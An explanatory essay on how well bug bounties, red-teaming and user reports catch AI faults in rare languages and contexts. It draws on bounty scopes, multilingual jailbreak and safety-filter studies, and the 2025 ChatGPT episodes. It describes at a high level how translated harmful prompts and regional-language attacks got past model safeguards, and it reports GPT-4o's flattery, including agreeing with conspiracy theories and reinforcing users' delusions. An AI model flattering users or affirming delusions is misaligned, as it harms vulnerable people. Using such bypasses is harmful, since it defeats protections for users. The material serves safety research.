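On Wooyun, a Chinese platform that closed in 2016, hunters could report flaws in almost any organisation's website without asking first. The organisation then had 45 days to deal with the report before Wooyun published the details. Most hunters earned prestige but no money, although some companies sent them gifts.

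*An exploratory study of white hat behaviors in a web vulnerability disclosure program* (Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, 2014) covers three and a half years of Wooyun's records, in which 3,254 hunters filed 16,446 reports. The security news site Dark Reading, which interviewed the researchers, wrote that reports about low-traffic websites began to outnumber those about the most popular ones as the number of active hunters grew. Hunters faced more competition and chose a wider variety of targets.

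This is the best evidence that crowdsourced scrutiny can extend beyond the most widely used systems. Nobody directed the hunters to small sites or paid them extra to go there. They seem to have gone because the large sites were crowded with other hunters.

It doesn't show that a typical small site got much attention, because low-traffic websites are so much more numerous that they can receive most of the reports while each receives very few. Campus Technology's *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community* (2015) gives the number of websites in the data as 4,269, which works out to fewer than four reports per site on average. As a hypothetical example, if 200 of the sites were popular and received half the reports, they would have averaged about 41 reports each, and the low-traffic sites about 2. The small sites might still have been well covered relative to their number of visitors.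 But the 4,269 sites are only those that received at least one report, and we don't know how many small sites nobody looked at.

The 191 most productive bug hunters filed about half the reports and mostly specialised in two common kinds of flaw. The other 3,063 averaged about three reports each but found more of the less common kinds. If rare faults in AI are similar, a programme that caters only to its most productive hunters will miss many of them.

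Wooyun also reached a much wider range of organisations than HackerOne. Its reports affected about 70 times as many organisations as the 99 that had public programmes on HackerOne at the time, according to Penn State's *IST researchers aim to help companies fortify cyber defenses*. The HackerOne organisations were all IT companies, Grossklags told the FTC conference, while Wooyun's hunters also reported flaws at banks, schools and government bodies. Zhao concluded that giving hunters more control might improve coverage.

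The extra coverage was less useful than it sounds, because many organisations couldn't respond. Popular companies handled most of their reports adequately, but smaller ones often didn't, and about a quarter of all reports on Wooyun went entirely unhandled. After 45 days, attackers could read about flaws that nobody had repaired. In *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities*, Ruohonen and Allodi (2018) found a similar problem on Open Bug Bounty, another platform where hunters can report on sites that never invited them. They studied nearly 160,000 flaws reported there and found that the platform evaluated reports very quickly but website owners were slow to make repairs.

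Together these studies suggest that permission largely decides whether hunters look at a target at all. Among targets open to them, popularity raises the number of reports, though competition pushes some hunters towards less crowded targets. The two platforms aren't fully comparable, because they operated under different laws and rewarded hunters differently. Still, a difference in popularity can't plausibly explain why the platform that admitted only organisations that had signed up reached 99 of them, while the other reached about 7,000.

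A low-traffic target can also matter to people who never use it. Grossklags pointed out that attackers can steal passwords from an obscure website and try them on more valuable ones, so large companies benefit when small sites are secure. This argument applies more to security flaws than to bad chatbot advice, which usually harms only the person who receives it and perhaps those around them.

### What AI companies pay for

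For AI, a bounty's scope may be a bigger obstacle than a system's obscurity. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of a model's answers unless they also affected security. OpenAI's reason, quoted by TechTarget, was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs" that can be directly fixed. Hunters could report such problems on OpenAI's feedback form, but for no reward. By March 2026 the programme had paid for 409 security flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

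The company's reason is sensible and helps explain why bounties work poorly for rare contexts. A programmer can often repair a security flaw by changing a few lines of code. But if a chatbot gives poor medical answers in a language with few speakers, there may be no single mistake to correct. The developer may need more training data in that language and people who can check the results. A hunter who reports one bad answer has found a symptom of a larger problem, so it is unclear whether a second hunter's report of a different bad answer is a duplicate.

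In March 2026 OpenAI added a second bounty for safety problems (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks that hijack an AI agent, harmful actions by agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around its account controls. It doesn't list bias or poor performance in particular languages. A report about either might still earn a reward if it showed a direct route to user harm and a distinct, practical fix, but OpenAI decides this case by case. A bug hunter can therefore expect payment for finding a way to hijack an agent, but might get nothing for reporting a dangerous answer in Bengali.

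Hijacking attacks must also succeed at least half the time to qualify. This excludes attacks that succeed only occasionally, even though these could affect many people in a heavily used product. A fault that occurs reliably in an unusual context can still qualify, because the hunter can recreate the context.

Anthropic's main bounty covers its infrastructure and code. It excludes harmful content, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and hallucinations (confident false statements), which Anthropic asks people to report by email. Anthropic pays for some model faults under a separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which targets "universal" jailbreaks (those that work whatever the user asks). OpenAI has a private programme with a similar aim in biology, and recently raised its top reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

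Paying the most for universal jailbreaks makes sense if the aim is to prevent the worst misuse, and fixing one protects people in every context. Hunters may even try rare languages to get around a safeguard. But they will be looking for a way to make the model help an attacker, and will have no financial reason to check whether it gives speakers of those languages good advice.

Bug bounties may already have many hunters who read South Asian languages, whereas Community Notes seems to lack such reviewers. Of the 159 hunters who rated programmes for Akgul and colleagues, 64 lived in South Asia, more than in any other region. These hunters are mostly young men interested in computer security, so they wouldn't represent all speakers, but they could at least recognise a bad AI answer in those languages.

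Companies can also pay people to find bias, as Twitter did in 2021. After users showed that its image cropping favoured white faces, Twitter offered prizes of up to $3,500 for evidence of other harms from the same algorithm. The winning entry showed that the algorithm preferred faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. The second showed that it tended to crop out older and disabled people, and the third that it favoured Latin script over Arabic. So when the scope included bias, hunters found faults affecting uncommon users and a neglected script. But this was a single contest about an algorithm already under suspicion, and its code was available to anyone. Outsiders can rarely examine a current chatbot so closely.

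### Small deployments

Hunters may also lack permission to test the software built around the model in a small deployment. Suppose a hunter suspects a flaw in a clinic's booking assistant. If the flaw is in the underlying model, the model's developer may pay for the report. If it is in software that the clinic's supplier added, the hunter needs the supplier's permission, and the supplier probably has no bounty programme. For tests involving the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data, OpenAI's safety bounty requires hunters to follow the terms of any third party whose service they touch.

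There are no figures on how much attention hunters give to small AI products. The closest comparison is with websites, where only a few percent of even the world's top 100,000 had a matching programme. A supplier with a dozen clinics as customers is probably less likely to have one. A scan of a whole catalogue of custom chatbots or agent tools, including those hardly anyone uses, would be better evidence, especially if researchers then checked which of the faults hunters had already reported.

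Bug hunters do look at some of the software from which small AI deployments are built. The bounty platform huntr pays people to find security flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. It used to accept any project on the code-sharing site GitHub, but since November 2023 it has accepted only AI and machine-learning projects (Ayala, Ngo and Garcia, 2025). Scrutiny of those projects helps AI products with few users if they rely on them. But small projects outside AI lost a possible source of scrutiny, even if AI products depend on them.

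Fame is a poor measure of how many people a fault in a shared software component could affect. Ayala and colleagues give the example of left-pad, a piece of open-source code only 17 lines long. When its developer withdrew it in 2016, thousands of other projects stopped working, though few of the people affected can have heard of it. A bug hunter who picks a little-known library may therefore protect more users than one who picks a well-known app.

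### When searching becomes cheap

AI models can now search software for flaws with little human help, and this changes which targets are worth a hunter's time. In an example with invented numbers, an obscure program has a 1 in 20 chance of containing a flaw that would earn $500. The expected reward of $25 wouldn't pay for a day of a skilled person's work, but it would cover a $5 automated search. A researcher with no interest in rewards could also afford to search thousands of programs that no hunter would have examined by hand.

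Easier searching will help most with open-source code, which anyone can inspect on their own computer, because it doesn't widen a bounty's scope or give hunters permission to test a private system. Attackers can inspect that code just as easily, so the maintainers of an obscure program can no longer assume that nobody will bother to look.

Someone still has to check the reports. Ayala and colleagues surveyed and interviewed maintainers of open-source projects, most of whom had received reports through huntr. Such maintainers typically have no security background and too little funding. The problems participants rated hardest to deal with were hunters who cared mainly about money or public credit for a flaw, and the pressure to review reports. These answers date from the first half of 2024, when searching for flaws took much more human effort than it does now.

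The pressure on maintainers has since grown. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, announced that they were ending their bug bounty because they were getting so many poor reports, many written with AI. A project with one part-time volunteer has less capacity than curl's experienced maintainers to sort real flaws from plausible mistakes, so it could receive far more scrutiny than before and end up no safer. AI may help by checking reports and drafting fixes, but the volunteer still has to decide whether to trust the result.

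The same limit applies to automated red-teaming, which uses AI to search for bad answers instead of bad code. A program can cheaply ask a chatbot thousands of questions in Bengali, but the answers must still be judged by people who read Bengali or by another AI model, which may share the chatbot's weaknesses.

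## Which languages, places and people does red-teaming cover?

Organised red-teaming gives outsiders permission to attack an AI system, which many bug hunters lack, but the organisers decide in advance which harms count, which situations to imitate and whom to invite. Testers find a fault only if it falls within those choices and one of them can recognise it. For example, testers looking for racial bias may never ask about caste, and even those looking for caste bias will find little if none of them knows how people express it.

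### How instructions limit a search

Some of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed asked testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named one risk and broke it into subcategories. To see how much this matters, the researchers rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An AI attacker used the resulting 45 versions to produce 22,500 attacks on five models. Changing the kind of harm altered the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the model.

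Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't certify the absence of harms it didn't test for. Their simulation supports this only indirectly, because it measured how often the attacking program produced the harms listed in its instructions and couldn't show which others it overlooked. Human testers may also stray from their instructions more than a program does, or test for harms that concern them personally.

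More red-teaming effort doesn't widen coverage when the organisers fix the list of behaviours to test. In spring 2025 Gray Swan (2025), a company that hosts red-teaming contests, ran a month-long public contest with the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models to provoke 44 harmful behaviours that the organisers had chosen, an average of about 41,000 attempts per behaviour. They won $171,800 in prizes, but the prizes gave them no reason to look for harmful behaviours outside the list.

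### Who took part in public exercises

Public red-teaming of chatbots became prominent in 2023, when the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest exercise up to that point. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that the practice has remained narrow. Most testing is in English, and most of it examines the model without the product built around it. Testing the model alone is bad for small deployments because the faults peculiar to them lie outside the model.

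The US pilot of autumn 2024 was open to any adult living in the country. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, it used three scenarios, in which participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and TV guide reveal spoilers. The meal planner scenario could have exposed dangers to people with rare medical conditions, but only if someone with such a condition enrolled or another tester thought to pose as one.

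A second US exercise followed in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security. The organisers picked the testers from the pilot's 30 highest scorers. The paper describes them as a team from many backgrounds and disciplines, but choosing by score favours people who did well on the pilot's list of harms. They tested office software from four owners who had applied to take part. Such events may help smaller companies, as the paper claims, but only those that hear of the event and volunteer.

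Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) let testers help choose which biases to test for. Its 2024 exercise brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asia-Pacific countries, and more than 300 people from seven countries joined online. Before the testing, each country's experts chose the three kinds of bias that concerned them most. India's experts included caste, and South Korea's included physical appearance. IMDA's chart of categories also had disability and sexual orientation, but no country's experts put either in their top three. They may still have considered both important, but experts limited to three choices will tend to pick prejudices that affect large groups over those that affect small ones.

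Participants wrote prompts as ordinary users would, in English and in a regional language, and collected 1,335 biased answers from four models in half a day. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of these answers, but that share depends partly on how many prompts testers wrote in each language. If 69.4% of all prompts were in regional languages, the models gave biased answers at the same rate in both. IMDA says that the testers' language skills influenced the figure.

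The second Singapore exercise, in January 2026, does give success rates. IMDA (2026) reports that more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract hidden information from seven simulated apps, in English and in one regional language per country. The new languages included Khmer, Lao and Burmese. IMDA sorts the testers' techniques into four groups. Attempts succeeded more often in the regional languages for three of the groups, by about 1, 11 and 31 percentage points, and less often for the fourth, by 11 points. The regional figures are averages across countries, but an approach that worked quickly in Vietnamese did much less well in Malay. The averages could therefore hide a serious weakness in Lao or Khmer.

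The number of regional languages rose from eight to twelve between the two exercises, but the subject changed from cultural bias to information leaks. So nobody has tested the models for cultural bias in Khmer or Lao in this series.

### Joint testing by government institutes

Government AI institutes have compared languages more systematically. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe tests by institutes from eight countries and the European Union. The institutes gave two freely downloadable models up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili, Malay and Telugu. Human reviewers made the final decision on whether each answer was acceptable. Safety was usually slightly worse outside English, but in every language it was within about 10–15% of the English level.

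This is fairly reassuring about the harms on the list, which covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. But all the prompts were originally in English. Some translations still contained English names, and the institutes recommend adapting prompts to each culture. Most results also come from a single run with few reviewers per language.

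The institutes chose languages for which they had native speakers, so coverage depended on who belonged to the group. Swahili was the only African language, and Kenya was the only African member. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) traces Kenya's part in the three joint exercises published so far. Kenya began by annotating answers. By the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers were designing their own tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation, so local testers added to the situations tested.

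However, Singapore and the UK led that exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself, though the published record may be incomplete. If Kenya didn't run them, it may be unable to repeat its tests on a new model without another institute's help. The researchers found the same pattern in twelve African evaluation projects. When Africans designed a test but others controlled the computing power, funding or access to models, the evaluators were at most partly independent.

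### The same prompts in six languages

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) makes a small but clear comparison between English and five less-tested languages. Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard English collection, and used a program to translate them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad then gave all six versions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and used a second program to label each answer safe or unsafe. The test took about two hours on a laptop.

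Gaikwad left out 25 requests about copyright because they turned out to measure language ability. The model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write any fluent lyrics in Yoruba. The other 75 requests were 50 standard ones and 25 "contextual" ones, which come with background text.

| Language | Unsafe answers to 50 standard requests | Unsafe answers to 25 contextual requests | Total of 75 |
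|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 (9.3%) |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 (10.7%) |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 (10.7%) |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 (9.3%) |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 (6.7%) |

Outside English, 35 of the 375 answers (9.3%) were unsafe. About a fifth of the answers to contextual requests were unsafe, compared with about 4% for standard ones. None of the 75 English answers were unsafe, so someone who tested this model only in English would have found nothing wrong, although the true rate in English could still be a few per cent.

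Gaikwad calculates that a gap this large would arise by chance only about 0.13% of the time if the true rates were equal. The calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, but they come from the same 75 requests, and a few poorly guarded requests could fail in every language. Comparing English with one language at a time avoids this problem. The probability is then about 3% for Tagalog and under 0.5% for Swahili and Bengali, so the gaps are still unlikely to be due to chance, though the evidence is weaker than the pooled figure suggests.

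Machine translation is a second weakness. When Gaikwad kept only the requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed, the rates moved by at most 2.4 percentage points. Gaikwad regards the results as a lower bound, arguing that requests written by local people would expose more failures. That may be true, but a clumsy translation can also obscure a request's harmful meaning and so produce an unsafe answer that a native speaker's wording wouldn't.

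The labels are the least certain part, because no speaker of these languages checked them. The 24% rate for contextual requests in Yoruba, for example, is based on six answers. Even much larger models make mistakes as judges. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's safety labels for 3,000 answers, many of them in South Asian languages, with those of bilingual annotators. Agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gaikwad's labelling program may well have labelled unsafe answers as safe more often than the reverse. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that programs of the same family tended to mistake harmful material in African languages for safe, though those programs were judging users' requests and Gaikwad's was judging answers.

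### Better models and local material

Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, so it is a poor guide to what most people use now. Azime and colleagues provide newer results for ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Wolof and Zulu. They wrote harmless and harmful requests based on scenarios specific to each country, such as local ethnic tensions or problems getting healthcare. An AI judge then scored how safely each model handled the requests, from 0 to 100.

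| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

These scores measure quality, so they can't be read as failure rates. The judge was also an OpenAI model, like the top-scoring model. Still, the gap is 2 points for the best model and 44 for the one Gaikwad tested, so an English-only test would mislead much less about a leading commercial model than about a small free one. A supplier with little money may well choose a small free model, so the problem could be worst in small deployments.

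GPT-5.6 Luna scored 86.2 for language quality in African languages and 99.0 in English. In weaker models, poor language made the safety results hard to interpret. Many answers to harmful requests gave no help only because they were garbled or incomplete, and a program that counts refusals could wrongly include these. The same model would presumably give garbled answers to a harmless question about medicine. A model can therefore have a low rate of harmful answers in a rare language and still serve that language's speakers poorly.

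Safety filters, which read a conversation and decide whether the AI broke the rules, also do worse in African languages. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as filters, using material from an earlier project in which 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries wrote questions likely to cause trouble. Its score combines missed violations with false alarms, and 100 is perfect. DeepSeek-3.1, the best in African languages, scored 98.4 when everything was in English and 80.6 when both the rules and the conversations were in an African language. NeMoGuard, a specialised filter, fell from 36.9 to 1.4. PolyGuard, a multilingual filter, did slightly better in African languages than in English, but scored only about 60 in both. The models compared by language were wrong on about 24% of the Swahili conversations and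 44% of those in Nyanja, a language of Malawi.

Part of that drop may come from the translations. AI models had turned the experts' questions into rules and conversations, which Google Translate then put into ten languages. Native speakers checked samples in only four of them. The researchers had also planned to include Tumbuka, another language of Malawi, but left it out because its translations scored close to zero on an automatic quality check. Machine translation can extend a test to many languages at little cost, but it may fail for the languages with the least text online. Those languages are also among the least likely to have been tested in other ways.

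All the languages in these exercises have millions of speakers. The results say little about the thousands of smaller ones.

### Would automation notice a missing entry?

Several studies have found that automated red-teaming discovers more faults than people do, faster and at lower cost. Gaikwad accepts this finding but disagrees with some readers' conclusion that human testers are becoming unnecessary. The studies give people and programs the same fixed list of harms, which reflects the law, language and institutions familiar to the people who wrote it, who mostly work in a few Western countries. A program can search the list more thoroughly than any person, but it won't discover that a harm is missing by searching harder. To notice that, someone usually has to know a place where the missing harm occurs.

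Gaikwad supports the argument with two older cases. Academic cryptographers spent about two decades checking the mathematics of their systems. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found nearly all of it exploited faulty equipment, bad installation or human procedures. In the second case, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

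The cryptography case fits the argument well, but the oximeter case fits only in part. Researchers had documented the oximeter fault by 2005, and it then went unrepaired for fifteen years. A longer list of things to test would not have led to a repair.

Gaikwad names three results that would refute the argument. The first is that an automated attacker working from an English-centred list finds harms specific to other cultures as often as local testers do. The second is that the harms that English tests miss are scattered at random across languages and countries. The third is that a reporting system takes up harms in other languages as quickly as harms in English, since users' reports could then fill the gaps in the list.

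Gaikwad's test bears on the second of these, and the failures did occur in languages other than English. But every failure was a harm already on HarmBench's list. The test therefore shows that English results can't substitute for results in Bengali or Yoruba, but not that the list is missing a harm. It also counts slightly in favour of automation, because it found these failures in two hours on a laptop, without help from anyone who speaks the languages.

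*Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether automation can produce local cases. The researchers collected 9,815 English, Hindi and Spanish articles in which fact-checkers in India and the United States had examined false claims. A program grouped the claims into 501 recurring stories, and an AI model used these to write requests for disinformation. Several of the models tested complied with more than 80% of the requests in every language and country.

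The claims hardly overlapped between languages and countries. When the researchers grouped them, 95% of the groups came mostly from one language and one country, and English-language claims from India were distinct from American ones. Translating an American list into Hindi would therefore have missed most of what circulates in India. Contrary to the expected pattern, the two Llama models resisted requests in Spanish better than those in English.

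This doesn't refute Gaikwad, because the program wasn't confined to an English-centred list. Local fact-checkers had supplied the knowledge, and the researchers had already decided that disinformation was the harm to look for. But it weakens the practical conclusion that every exercise needs local testers, because a program can reuse what local people have already written. The method only works where such records exist, and even in the United States the researchers found only 646 suitable articles in Spanish, compared with 2,633 in English. The method also discards isolated claims to focus on recurring stories, so it may drop the rarest cases even in a country with many fact-checkers.

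A language model can also suggest local situations from what it learned in training. Grok 3 generated the scenarios in *AfriGuard*, and people from each country judged whether they were plausible and true to local life. In preliminary trials, models had often lacked recent knowledge of particular countries. The broad categories also drew on the work of two specialists in African AI policy, so the study can't show what a model would find alone.

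To test Gaikwad's first condition fairly, researchers would have to give local testers and an automated attacker the same system and count the culture-specific harms each found. None of these studies did that. For now, the argument holds for programs that only search a given list, but it is much less certain for programs that can draw on local records or propose entries for local people to check.

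### What researchers choose to audit

Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, reviewed 176 published studies that check the algorithms of online platforms, such as search engines, social networks and shops, for problematic behaviour. Researchers chose the questions in these audits. Only 32 of the studies gathered data through crowdsourcing, and only 13 concerned generative AI. They are still useful here because the platforms are open to users around the world, so difficulty of access can't explain which countries and languages researchers picked.

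The United States featured in 100 of the audits, followed by Germany with 24. India appeared in three or four (the review gives both figures). English was a focus of 132 studies, or 75.4% of those where language mattered, followed by German with 15. Mandarin Chinese had five. Hindi, with about 609 million speakers, had none, although some of the 17 studies that used a mixture of unnamed languages may have included it. The location of researchers explains this imbalance better than the number of speakers or the amount of material online, as 96 of the papers had an author based in the United States. English accounts for about 49% of web content, a much smaller share than it has of the audits.

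Popularity doesn't fully explain the choice of platform either. Google Search had 67 audits and YouTube had 31, but Instagram and LinkedIn, which are also popular, had only one or two each. Researchers seem to return to platforms they know how to test from earlier studies.

The studies also covered a narrow range of people. Only 46 looked at how a platform treated particular groups. Of those, 38 looked at gender, nearly always as male or female, while 17 looked at age, 17 at race, three at religion and three at sexuality. Urman and colleagues added a category whenever they found a study that had examined it, and they had none for disability.

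## Who reports problems, and can company logs stand in for those who do not?

Most chatbot failures never lead to a user report, and rare users face extra obstacles to reporting. This limits what ought to be a good way to learn about rare cases. Auditors and red-teamers have to think of a context before they can test it, but users are already in it and could report the faults they find, whatever their language, job or illness.

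### From a bad answer to a useful report

A bad answer leads to a usable report only if the user notices that it is bad, blames the system, knows where to report it and thinks reporting is worth the effort, and if the recipient understands the report. Small disadvantages at each of these five steps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that typical users get through each step 80% of the time and rare users 60%. About 33% of the failures typical users meet would then produce a report that the recipient understands, compared with about 8% for rare users.

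AI errors are hardest to notice for people who rely on an AI to do something they can't do themselves. A blind person who asks for a description of a photograph can't check the description against the image. If the AI misreads the dose on a medicine bottle, they may not find out until a sighted friend reads the label. Sighted people would catch the error at once, but they have little reason to ask an AI for help with it. Speakers of a small language may have nowhere to check a claim if their language has few websites or reference books. Someone with a delusion has no reason to complain about a chatbot that agrees with it.

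Before reporting a problem, people also have to decide that the system is at fault. Research on consumer fraud suggests how much this matters. *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* reports that 43% of people who paid for an item that never arrived complained to the seller or manufacturer, compared with 6% of those who bought a fraudulent computer repair. A missing parcel has an obvious explanation, but a computer that still runs badly might have a new fault. AI users can have similar doubts. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which people examining an algorithm weren't sure whether its behaviour counted as harmful, especially when they didn't know what others had experienced. Rare users have fewer people to compare experiences with.

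Few fraud victims complain to anyone besides the seller. According to Public Citizen's summary of the same research, 4.8% went to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private US organisation that handles complaints about companies. More educated victims were more likely to complain. An easier form mainly helps people who have already found it. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2025) studied a redesign of the FTC's fraud-reporting website that raised completed online complaints by 28%. Most of the increase came from a larger share of visitors finishing the form, rather than from more visitors.

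Many of the user discoveries that Shen and colleagues list began with people well equipped to report a fault. The person who noticed that Google Photos had labelled Black friends as "gorillas" was a programmer, and researchers started both of the listed investigations into Twitter's image cropping. Dai and colleagues point out that the list drew on cases already prominent on social media. It therefore can't show how many discoveries by less well-equipped people got no attention.

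Whether anyone understands a report depends on the company. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 people from nine technology companies who had involved users in testing AI for harmful behaviour. The interviewees had trouble recruiting testers with the relevant background and drawing conclusions from the testers' answers. A team that settles disagreements by majority vote may hide the bias it is looking for. If only the three testers in a hundred who belong to a religious minority find a caption offensive, the other 97 will outvote them.

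### Complaint rates in different communities

*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) uses nine US fraud cases to distinguish a lack of complaints from a lack of problems. Raval, who works at the FTC, identified the victims from the companies' own customer records and compared their postcodes with those of people who had complained about the same companies.

Complaints were scarce in every case. There were between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims in the five cases where victims lost about $110 or less on average, and between 28 and 144 in the three where they lost thousands of dollars.

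Raval then estimated how complaints per victim varied with a neighbourhood's racial and ethnic make-up, after allowing for income, education, age and several other factors. The number fell by 61% as the share of Black residents rose from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. When Raval analysed each case separately, the difference was statistically significant in six of the nine cases for Black residents and five for Hispanic residents. The gap reflects a lower reporting rate rather than a small population, since these communities number tens of millions of people.

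Lack of information doesn't seem to explain the gap. Someone who has lost thousands of dollars almost certainly knows it and has good reason to find out where to complain, so if ignorance were the main obstacle, the gap should largely disappear in cases with big losses. In those cases it shrank from 76% to 47% for Hispanic neighbourhoods but grew from 52% to 80% for Black neighbourhoods.

Raval considers a lack of trust more likely. In a national survey, 39% of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. Distrust of government doesn't fit the evidence, because all three groups trusted officials about equally and the gap in complaints also appeared at the private Better Business Bureaus. Raval calls the evidence for a wider alienation from society limited. If that explanation is right, though, a company can't close a similar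 gap just by advertising its reporting form.

Language barriers don't fit the evidence either, because the gap for Hispanic neighbourhoods was smaller where more residents were born abroad or spoke a language other than English. But Spanish is the second most spoken language in the United States, so the result is little evidence about languages that nobody at a complaints office can read.

Differences in how often victims complain are large enough to make raw counts misleading. In 2015, heavily Black communities had only slightly more complaints per head than communities with few Black residents. After Raval adjusted for the heavily Black communities' lower tendency to complain, their estimated fraud rate was more than three times as high. The data describe neighbourhoods, and individuals within them may behave differently. The figures for chatbots may well differ, but AI companies usually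 have no list of victims to compare with their complaints, so they could have a gap of this size and not know it.

### Flattery and delusions

In spring 2025 ChatGPT had two faults at about the same time that came to light in very different ways. The first was the flattery that followed the GPT-4o update in the third week of April. Besides the alarming answers about conspiracy theories and medication, users complained that the new version was annoying and buggy and promised more than it delivered. Some noticed that it did worse on quantitative tasks. People also began testing it deliberately, for example with monologues by unsavoury fictional characters. OpenAI had restored the earlier version by 29 April, and it published two explanations of what had gone wrong.

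Dai and colleagues think much of the collecting of reports happened on X itself. Likes and reposts of users' examples showed everyone, including OpenAI, how many people had the same problem and agreed it was a problem.

In the second fault, people appeared to have developed "spiritual delusions" through talking to ChatGPT. Reddit threads described severe mental health crises, many of which had been going on for weeks, so the April update couldn't be the whole cause. Long-running conversations seemed to matter more. *Rolling Stone* covered the subject in May and *The New York Times* in June.

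The delusions drew no comparably rapid response to the one that followed the flattery. One obvious reason, according to Dai and colleagues, is that OpenAI could remove the flattery by going back to an older model, while the delusions had no such simple remedy. They also speculate that Reddit threads and magazine features are a poor way to add up reports. Both present individual stories, and a reader can't tell from a moving story whether the same thing has happened to ten people or a hundred thousand.

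The five steps suggest further reasons. The people with delusions were the least likely to see anything wrong, so someone close to them would often have had to report it. A stranger also could not confirm the report by typing in one prompt. Dai and colleagues propose that reporting systems should accept accounts from friends and family, such as someone whose partner has been told by a chatbot for two weeks that they are a "chosen one".

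Better counting might have given some warning. Dai and colleagues describe other research which found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support on ChatGPT's main Reddit forum increased substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Anyone tracking these posts could have seen the increase almost as it happened, though not what share of all users it represented.

### A small share of 800 million people

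OpenAI could estimate that share from its own records, and it published figures six months after it withdrew the flattering update. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group.

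ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). Of that total, 0.07% is about 560,000 people and 0.15% is about 1.2 million. A context can be a tiny part of a product's traffic and still involve more people than use most AI products. Low exposure is therefore a poor explanation for the slow response to the delusions.

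These figures count people who showed signs of distress, whatever the cause and however well ChatGPT answered them. OpenAI doesn't give the share of these conversations that went wrong, so we can't calculate how many people ChatGPT failed. OpenAI estimates that an updated GPT-5 broke the company's guidelines 65% less often in mental health conversations than the August 2025 version did. It also reports that the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% on a set of deliberately difficult conversations. The clinicians who judged ChatGPT's answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

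OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models. The tests already covered suicide and self-harm. The expansion followed reports from outside the company, but came only after the problem had become a national news story.

Rare problems are hard to count even with access to every message. OpenAI estimates that about 1 message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest. In a million messages, it would find 90 of the 100 real cases but wrongly flag about 1,000 other messages, so only about 1 in 12 flagged messages would be a real case. A small change in the rate of false alarms would alter the number of flagged messages far more than a real change in users' health. Detectors can also miss serious cases. OpenAI's *Helping people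 when they need it most* reports that some content got past the company's filters because they rated it as less severe than it was.

### RegretsReporter

Organised reporting can reach people who are overlooked on social media. In 2020 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, released RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The extension also let Mozilla count the videos its volunteers watched, a measure of exposure that outsiders seldom have.

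Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) covers 3,362 reports made between July 2020 and May 2021. Volunteers in countries where English is the main language reported 11.0 of every 10,000 videos they watched. Volunteers elsewhere reported 17.5, about 60% more. Among the reported videos that Mozilla's research assistants thought YouTube should remove or stop recommending, 36% of those not in English were about the pandemic, compared with 14% of those in English.

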